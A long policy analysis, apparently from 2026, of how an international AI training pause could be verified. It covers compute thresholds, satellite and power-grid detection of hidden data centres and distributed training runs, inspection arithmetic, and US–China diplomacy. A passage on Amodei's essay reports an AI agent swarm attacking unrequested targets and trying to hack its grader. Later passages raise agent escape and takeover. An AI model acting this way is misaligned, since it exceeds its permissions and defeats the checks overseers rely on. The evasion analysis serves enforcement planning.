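An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A site with 10,000 of them performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month, 10²⁶ in under ten months and 10²⁷ in about eight years.

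Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second. The higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume is about half of this and would cut all four run times by 60%, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a little over three years.

The formula also gives the number of H100s a violator would need to reach each limit within a year. The table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed and require 1 kW each.

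| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Would outsiders find an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 80 kW | almost certainly not |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 800 kW | probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 MW | perhaps |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 MW | probably |

Searching for buildings could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest in current proposals, but would be almost useless for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A state that hid 100,000 H100s could exceed even the highest limit. A violator who took longer than a year would need fewer chips, but would also give informers more time to come forward.

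A low limit is still useful as a safety margin. A model trained for a year on 80 hidden chips would be worse than many models already in use, so the pause can remain effective despite small undetected violations as long as that margin lasts.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

Scher and Thiergart estimate that new methods make training about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. In an open race, developers with the most chips benefit from the same discoveries and can stay ahead, but a pause stops the permitted models from improving, which lets a hidden site catch up.

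Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. Suppose it is 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, so that a violator needs 80,000 H100s for a year. If efficiency triples annually, the violator will need only 10,000 in just under two years, and a site that size is at the limit of what satellites can find. After four years the number is about 1,000, and the site looks like many hospitals and supermarkets from above. To keep covering the same danger, the parties would have to lower their limit from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ FLOP over those four years, and find much smaller sites each time they lowered it.

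Controls on research could slow this decline. If efficiency tripled only every three years, the fall from 80,000 chips to 10,000 would take almost six years instead of two. AI systems that do research could speed it up. If efficiency improved ninefold each year, the same fall would take about 11 months. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found conflicting evidence on whether automation was already accelerating progress. Anthropic's own measurements suggested a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's showed no recent change. Neither set measures efficiency directly, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly the number of chips needed would fall.

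Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres, partly because data centres can be hard to find. By their figures, 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide a site of that size. They add that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI, so a general search would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, including some that run secret government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination, whatever the size of the site.

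Tracking would not find chips that were already missing, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous every year. If the parties could not account for 100,000 H100s at the start, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, after two years those chips could do as much as 900,000 could have done at the start. The parties would gain most from searching early, while a dangerous project still needed a large site and people still remembered where the chips had gone.

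## Training spread over many small sites

A search for large data centres can miss a forbidden run that uses distributed training, in which developers train a single model on chips at many separate sites. The satellite methods that Koopmanschap and Barten describe work for sites down to about 10 MW. A site just below the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100e draws only about 26 kW, and enough of these sites could together complete a run that the treaty bans.

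In ordinary training, all the chips update one shared model after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites exchange and average their changes, so far less data has to travel between them. One organisation can run all the sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or many can contribute, as they did for INTELLECT-1, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

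The technique has ordinary commercial uses. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google that keeps training when some hardware fails. Critics of AI regulation had already seen that the technique could undermine limits on computing. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that such a limit gives developers "precise instructions" for avoiding it, because they can split up the run.

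*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study for MIRI, estimates the cost of this with a simulator based on published experiments. Unregistered sites with $1.6 million of hardware could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within about two years. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take $31 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP would take $3.8 billion. The cost rises faster than the amount of compute because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

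The resulting models would be worse than these FLOP figures suggest. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single large data centre. Small sites have little memory, so the model would be far too small to make good use of so much training.

The estimates for the larger runs are also uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceeding that limit is therefore only a modest step beyond what researchers have already done, but 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times the largest published run. The simulator's main efficiency figures also come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

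### MIRI's memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes a gap in the draft treaty. The treaty banned unregistered networks of chips that train a model together, but if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network. The registration limit also counted only computing speed, so a site could stay below it and still have enough memory to hold a large model.

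MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. A site that exceeds either limit must register. Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. MIRI says this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman, in the full paper published a month later, estimates an increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary research workstations and single servers remain well below the memory limit.

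The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because each gives inspectors and informers another chance to discover the project. MIRI relies on the draft's existing rules on chip tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to detect such projects. It expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it impossible to keep all of them quiet.

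That number may be much too high for most runs. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed faster internet connections. Under the memory limit, the modified simulator gives 298 sites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's paper. The estimate reaches tens of thousands only at 10²⁷ FLOP, where it is about 34,000.

### What a small site looks like on the power grid

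In a study published in November 2026, Parshall examined whether the American power grid could reveal these sites. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling adds about 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kW. That is as much as about 20 average American households, which use 1.2 kW each. Newer chips could lower the site's draw to between 15 and 18 kW, but even that would be highly unusual for a house, which would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year.

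Businesses use more power, so Parshall looks at the pattern of use as well as the amount. A customer's load factor is its average load over a year divided by its peak load. A typical business that averages 26 kW has a load factor of about 0.5, so its demand might peak at 52 kW in the day and fall well below 26 kW at night. A training site runs at nearly full power around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. If the operator ran it only half the time to look more normal, the project would need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

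About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have an average load above 25 kW, far too many for inspectors to visit. Inspectors could narrow the search by load factor. Among 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 490,000 buildings of this size in a national model, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. This estimate is rough because the measured buildings were mostly universities and public buildings, and all of them used at least about twice as much power as the smallest training sites. Getting the data would be fairly easy, since about 85% of American commercial meters can already record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes.

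A site that bypassed its meter would escape this check, but the utility could find it by energy balancing, which compares the power entering part of the grid with the power that customers' meters record there plus the losses in the wires. If a line carries 2,000 kW into a neighbourhood, and the meters and expected losses account for 1,970 kW, someone is using 30 kW that no meter records.

Parshall tested the method on data from the Caltech campus in California. The unexplained remainder normally varied by about 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW site switching on would stand out. Nobody has repeated this test on an ordinary utility line, which can serve more than a thousand customers whose meters record less often.

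### Electricity thieves in British Columbia

The best practical evidence that utilities can find loads of this size comes from illegal cannabis farms in Canada. BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, estimated that growers were stealing 500 GWh of electricity a year in 2006 and later raised the figure to 850 GWh, according to *Letter from Greg Reimer* (2016). Parshall estimates that a farm typically used 20 to 40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip site, and that there were around 4,000 farms at the peak.

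BC Hydro installed smart meters for nearly all its customers and compared their readings with measurements from about 9,000 points on the grid, a method called energy balancing. Field crews then investigated any mismatches. BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program* reports that theft fell by more than 80%. Energy balancing came late, when theft was already falling, so most of the drop probably came from the smart meters and the analysis of their data. The figures are the utility's own, and an opposition politician accused it of inventing theft estimates to justify the programme, which Reimer denied.

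Many thieves remained even after this success. BC Hydro expected up to 175 GWh of electricity theft in the 2016 financial year, enough to supply 500 to 1,000 farms at Parshall's estimate of their size. That is more sites than Parshall thinks a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need. But treaty inspectors might need to find only one site in a network if it led them to the others.

BC Hydro also had a financial reason to look for the growers, because they were not paying for their electricity. An AI developer who paid the bill would be a good customer, so utilities would probably search for such developers only if the government told them to.

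### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

Grid data are much less useful if a factory or hospital houses the chips behind its own meter, because the utility sees only a large customer using somewhat more power than before. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice chips that used less than a fifth of their host's total load. On this assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips unnoticed, and inspectors would have to choose among them at random.

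Suppose there are N possible hosts and S of them contain a hidden site. Let d be the probability that a visit to the right host succeeds, and g the probability of finding at least one site that the inspectors want to achieve. When the network has more than a few sites, they need

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

visits. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 131 sites, with g at 95% and every visit successful, this comes to about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. The next table gives Parshall's results for sites of different sizes, with the number of sites in brackets. It assumes that the memory limit does not constrain the violator.

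| Size of run | Visits a year, 16-chip sites | Visits a year, 128-chip sites | Visits a year, 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites or larger hosts. If inspectors did not know the size of the sites, they would need about 40,000 visits a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷.

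Parshall concludes that in many scenarios the number of visits is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, carries out each year. This makes the task look feasible for a national government, though OSHA's capacity is shrinking. Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026) reports that inspections fell 20% in 2025, and the trade magazine ISHN reports that the government planned only 24,929 for the 2026 financial year.

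The table assumes that every visit to the right host succeeds. If half failed, inspectors would need twice as many visits for a network of more than a few sites. Parshall also tested a very simple screen of monthly electricity use, which missed 17% to 26% of the sites that should have been large enough to notice. Adding the missed sites to the pool of possible hosts roughly doubles the number of visits again. Together, the two problems would raise the number of visits needed for 16-chip sites to about 10,000 a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and to more than 90,000 for 10²⁵. Better screening could reduce these numbers, but nobody has measured by how much.

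The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower still. In Rahman's simulator, two 16-chip sites are enough to exceed it within two years. By Parshall's formula, inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one of them, even if they never missed a hidden site they visited. Random inspections could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but would do little to enforce MIRI's.

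Finding a site might not be enough either, because 16 chips are legal without registration. Inspectors would have to show that the site belonged to a network, and Rahman is not certain they could. Some networks can keep training after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

### Why inspectors have two years

Parshall gives inspectors two years because a longer training run would not be worth starting. A developer who waited could use better chips and methods, and perhaps more money, and overtake a run already under way. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is

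T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where g_H is the growth rate of computing power per dollar, g_S that of the efficiency of training methods, and g_I that of spending. If something grows by a factor of x each year, its growth rate in this formula is the natural logarithm of x.

For a pause like MIRI's, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in methods and 3% in spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 per year, so T is about 740 days. At today's faster rates, T is about four and a half months. A pause that slowed progress would therefore make long secret runs more attractive.

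When a run uses many sites, the length of the window has little effect on the number of visits needed each year. With half the time, a violator would need twice as many sites, so each visit would be about twice as likely to find one. But finding a site near the end of the window may be too late, because the model could be almost finished. To get the 32% chance of discovery within the first 12 months that Gan's example requires, inspectors would need about 690 visits in that time for the 131-site run, if every visit to the right host succeeded.

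Inspectors can also raise the chance of discovery from 95% to 99% with only about 40% more visits. Parshall uses the condition p < G/(G + L) to argue that they should aim for a higher chance when a violator expects a large gain.

### Private groups

A private group would have to hide from its own government, which can read meters, search buildings and demand sales records. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that so few companies own large numbers of AI chips that governments could easily monitor their purchases. Cloud companies also know who rents computing power from them and could share records to catch a customer who splits a training run among several providers. These are good reasons to doubt that a known AI company could secretly build such a network, but they are weaker for a buyer of smuggled chips, whose purchases may not appear in any company's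 records.

Rahman's ratings of the main countermeasures show how much harder a state would be to catch:

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low |
| Memory limit | medium | medium |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low |

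These are judgements rather than measurements. The high rating for whistleblowers depends partly on the number of people involved. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need about one repair a year, so one or two technicians could maintain 131 sites. But electricians and staff at the host sites might also notice the equipment. If two people at each of the 131 hosts knew about it, and each had about a 1 in 680 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of discovery within 12 months would be 32%.

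China's ban on cryptocurrency mining suggests that a determined government can still miss many small users. In 2021 Beijing ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use and shut down the mines. Parshall cites Cambridge University data in which China's share of Bitcoin mining rose from almost zero in August to 22% in September, which the researchers interpreted as underground mining. In Jiangsu province, officials used internet traffic to known mining services, not grid data, to identify 4,502 internet addresses used for mining. The equipment at each address drew about 2.4 kW on average. A 16-chip site would draw about ten times as much, so it should be easier to find from electricity records.

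### When the government runs the grid

Parshall's results hold only where inspectors can trust the grid and meter data. A government with a secret project could withhold the data, change the readings or attribute the power to a fictitious customer. The calculation also leaves out electricity generated off the grid, which a military base could use.

Foreign inspectors would therefore need their own tamper-resistant meters on the grid, or a reliable way to check the government's. The United States has about 200,000 local lines carrying power from substations to customers. British Columbia used about six measuring points per line, so the same coverage would take about 1.2 million devices. Inspectors would also need access to customers' meters and permission to visit suspicious buildings. A defence ministry would probably object, because the data could show a rival which bases and factories used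 the most power.

False alarms would add to inspectors' work. If monitors designed to detect the electrical pattern of training raised one false alarm per line each day, inspectors would face about six million a month across the country. They would need a far more accurate method before they could use such alarms to choose which buildings to visit.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors chose hosts at random, 40 visits in two years would give them about a 2% chance of finding one of 131 sites among 235,000 hosts. Better intelligence would improve those odds, but the country's government could still block a visit. Rahman's medium rating for challenge inspections against states therefore looks too high for the treaty as drafted.

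A state has less reason than a private group to use tiny sites. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s at one site, drawing about 32 MW, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that load, and about half of them generate their own. A government could put the chips at a similar plant and avoid both the losses of distributed training and the risk of involving hundreds of hosts. Inspectors would then depend mainly on satellites, informers and the count of missing chips.

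Power meters would be easier to use at declared data centres, which foreign inspectors would already be allowed to enter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulations that a meter could distinguish training from permitted use of a finished model without relying on the operator's word. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. Small-scale training needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computing when disguised this way. Parshall suggests combining such meters with measurements of the power entering the site, which could reveal whether a government was powering hidden chips inside a declared data centre.

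## The slowdown proposals and US–China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 and agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but not to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Proposals to slow AI down came mainly from American companies and their employees.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had asked laboratories to stop but had not explained how anyone would check that they had. The new letter asked for less, since governments could develop the tools and never use them. However, governments could not verify a slowdown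 without such tools.

### A slowdown that would keep the American lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

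He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed that companies keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, rather than pause. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this was possible and they could verify compliance.

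Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. This is useful practice for a treaty because it shows whether outsiders can work inside a leading laboratory without leaking its secrets. But an American company gives up much less by admitting evaluators from an American research organisation than by admitting Chinese officials.

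The essay also urged Washington to withhold advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei also wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. In a separate paper on the competition with China, Anthropic describes how democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028, partly through tighter controls on computing power.

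A speed limit would make such a lead last longer. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries slow to half speed, China needs 12 months to reach the level American companies have today. A ceiling would eliminate the lead, because China could keep going until it reached the agreed level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not let China catch up this way, since its ceiling on new training is well below what American companies have already done. A deal that China found fair would probably need a ceiling above the current American frontier, which would mean accepting more danger.

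Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Both questions matter for a plan whose last step depends on Chinese cooperation. If Beijing believed the American lead would be decisive, it would have a strong reason to race during the earlier steps.

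### How Beijing heard it

Stan reports that the Chinese commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". The ministry, which is responsible for China's own export controls, treated the plan as an attempt to contain China. Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, published the remarks on 14 September with comments from three Chinese researchers.

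Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiang pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

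Global Times chose these researchers, so their agreement does not show how widely Chinese experts share their views. But Xiang's objection is fair, because Amodei asks for both cooperation and containment. Xiao's point about competition resembles the suspicion about Anthropic's motives that the Fudan University researchers expressed in June.

The ministry's argument was weaker where it treated a company's wishes as American policy. Washington had approved large chip sales to China in the first half of the year, which Amodei opposed. Two months after his essay, however, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, as he had asked. A Chinese official could reasonably observe that the American government had turned his proposals for restraining China into a rule before doing the same with his proposals for restraining American companies.

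Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the American think tank Carnegie, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists tend to distrust agreements with a country whose technology is ahead of theirs. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of any deal that might slow the country down or keep it in second place. Some also fear that American requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology.

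Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece by an American who had met Party advisers and laboratory directors, recounts a conversation in Beijing. The American said that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. American advocates often present the nuclear treaties as a model, but a Chinese negotiator may associate them with the side that lost the Cold War, even though arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse. A single remark is weak evidence of how Chinese negotiators see the treaties.

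### What the two governments agreed

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown in September and find a way to define urgent safety concerns. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, was more guarded but still advised against ruling out action by the two leaders, since fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda.

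Xi visited Washington for three days in late September. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The documents call the technology "super intelligence" because Trump preferred that term, although the dialogue covers AI in general. These details come from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

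The White House fact sheet does not define "incident". At talks before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. These could include a swarm of AI agents escaping its developer's control, but a government might prefer to keep such an escape secret because reporting it would reveal how capable its systems were. Without a definition, neither side can show that the other has failed to report an incident.

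The channel could still make a pause more likely if the two governments used it honestly. A government that trusts its own engineers faces a prisoner's dilemma, and reports of serious accidents in both countries might persuade it that the danger is shared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks for the United States, had already named runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon as the two main risks that the leaders needed to address, according to Townhall.

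The Chinese foreign ministry said a dialogue on AI would take place in November. No agreement to slow down followed. In early December Amodei still put the chance of China joining a pause at "very low", and the Chinese foreign ministry was still calling for a global framework.

Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen, where the two sides issued a statement on human control of military decisions. The statement follows a narrower agreement that President Joe Biden and Xi reached in Peru in November 2024, under which a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls that agreement modest but treats it as a starting point for more cooperation. Both governments can accept such a rule easily because neither wants a machine to start a war on its own, whereas a pause would require them to give up AI development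 that they do want.

None of these agreements requires either government to slow or stop the training of AI models, declare its chips, admit inspectors or act against smugglers. The United States did not offer to lift export controls in return for limits on Chinese AI, and China did not offer such limits. Even a complete and permanent ban on letting AI make military decisions would leave both countries free to build more capable systems.

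The governments also disagree about who should set any rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. China wants a global framework based on broad consensus. A treaty run by the two countries alone, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would require the United States to accept outside authority over its companies and China to drop its demand for wide participation, at least at first.

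Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to stabilize relations without relying on the two leaders' friendship. Regular contact would help a pause, which needs years of technical work between people who know each other. But it can end abruptly, as it did in 2022, when China broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

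### Would a threat bring China to the table?

In an October article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed a way to get more than dialogue. (Simon Goldstein is not the Gordon Goldstein who wrote about Anthropic's June report.) They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which Washington gives up a means of holding China back and both countries slow down.

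Washington could throttle China's AI industry by cutting off chips and rented computing power, or put pressure on the whole economy with tariffs and sanctions. Whether either threat would work depends on four things. Let R be what an open race is worth to China, A what the agreement is worth, and H what the race is worth if Washington hampers China. Let c be the probability, in China's view, that Washington would carry out the threat. China does better to sign if

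A > (1 − c)R + cH, that is, if c > (R − A)/(R − H).

Suppose R is 5, A is 4 and H is 2. China should sign if it sees more than a one in three chance that Washington will carry out its threat. If throttling does less damage and H is 3.5, the chance must exceed two in three. If H is above 4, China should not sign even if it is certain that Washington will act, because it would rather race under throttling than sign.

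Offering better terms can work as well as making the threat more credible. In the original example, raising the agreement's value to China from 4 to 4.5 lowers the required probability from 33% to 17%. But if China's leaders saw a deal signed under public pressure as another unequal treaty, its value to them might fall to 3, and the required probability would rise to 67%. Washington would therefore do better to make the threat in private and combine it with an offer that lets China catch up.

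Recent events make the threat of wider economic pressure hard to believe. Trump relaxed the controls on the H20 and the H200, and Burnham thinks fear of a trade dispute led to the H200 decision. An interview in Statecraft gives an example from outside AI. China buys most of Venezuela's and Iran's oil exports, and the interviewee thinks Trump could have used economic pressure to make it buy less. He seized tankers instead, because pressure would probably have wrecked his trade deal with China. This is one person's reading of Trump's motives, but it fits his decisions on chips.

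China is also less exposed to American tariffs than it used to be. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China has found other trading partners, become more self-reliant and created new legal tools for harming American economic interests. It has already used critical minerals and magnets for this purpose. At the September summit, the White House was still trying to restore rare earth shipments to what it called appropriate levels, and the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

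China's retaliation would probably hurt sooner than throttling would. If Washington stopped all chip sales, the chips already in China would keep working and the country would fall behind over months or years, but carmakers and weapons manufacturers have to stop production when they run out of magnets. An American president would face complaints from these industries long before the throttling had slowed Chinese AI enough to change Beijing's mind. Stockpiles and new mines outside China would make the American threat more credible, but they take years to build.

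Throttling aimed only at AI is more plausible. The Commerce Department restricted rented computing power just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China protested but did not cancel the meeting. The restriction affects a service that Chinese companies use heavily, whereas a new ban on H200 sales would withhold chips that Beijing has mostly refused to let in. Smuggling and Huawei's growing output limit the damage of either measure, so H may be closer to R than American officials assume.

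This proposal also conflicts with Amodei's. A threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing removes the threat. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave the controls in place whether or not China cooperated. China might still sign because it feared an AI disaster, but signing would not get the controls lifted.

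Congress could make throttling more credible by writing it into law, but a president could not then easily lift it as part of a deal. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports three bills on chip exports: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. To allow the exchange that Simon Goldstein and Salib propose, such laws would have to state what China could do to end the restrictions, such as admitting inspectors to its data centres.

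### Amodei's conditional yes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Most of the essay concerns American law, including required testing, evaluators inside companies and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also praises the White House for setting up the incident channel with China.

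Anthropic then announced a 14-day wait for its new models, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he had suggested for everyone. This fits his view that a company should not give up much alone, but it also shows how little a voluntary slowdown can achieve while competitors carry on.

On 6 December, Amodei said in a post on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally. But he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, but said "we should try". He believed it could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*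 (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "undesirable" a few weeks earlier. A verified global pause would address his worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay the benefits of AI, and he still thinks AI can be built safely. His December position is closer to Anthropic's June report, in which the company said it would expect to join a verifiable pause. In November, he may have had only unilateral or unverifiable pauses in mind. If so, his main objection is about enforcement, and better verification could change his mind.

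In the same post he described a slowdown that he considers more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies. Export controls, better security at laboratories and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, would hold China back enough to make this possible. China would also slow down a little, because the Communist Party would see AI as a political threat, as it once saw the country's technology companies. The two governments would negotiate limited restraints, such as incident hotlines and bans on the worst military uses.

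How much time this would gain depends on how far the controls slow China. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed. It then gains half a month of extra time for each month that the slowdown lasts, and the lead runs out as follows:

| China's speed, compared with today | Months until the lead is gone | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 6 months |
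| 75% | 24 | 1 year |
| 62.5% | 48 | 2 years |
| 50% | never | no limit |

If the controls do not slow China, the United States can gain only as much time as its lead. To gain the one or two years that Amodei hopes for, it would have to cut Chinese progress by between a quarter and three eighths. The necessary cut may be smaller, because China learns from American advances and would have fewer to learn from. It would be larger if the lead is shorter than six months.

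Smuggling matters even more to this slowdown than to a pause. China would have no agreement to enforce, so dealers there could keep selling restricted chips openly. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips already provide about a third of China's computing power. The plan also gives Beijing no reason to let anyone verify how fast it is developing AI. American companies would have to judge from published models and intelligence reports whether China's progress allowed them to stay slow.

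Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a good argument for modest measures such as testing and short waits, which would use up little of the lead, but a much weaker one for a slowdown lasting years.

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the post on 8 December without accepting or rejecting a pause. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and for measures to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). This was milder than the commerce ministry's reply in September, perhaps because a pause that included China would also bind American companies. Trump has rejected calls to pause, arguing that restrictions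 would give China an edge. That objection applies much less if China had to pause too.
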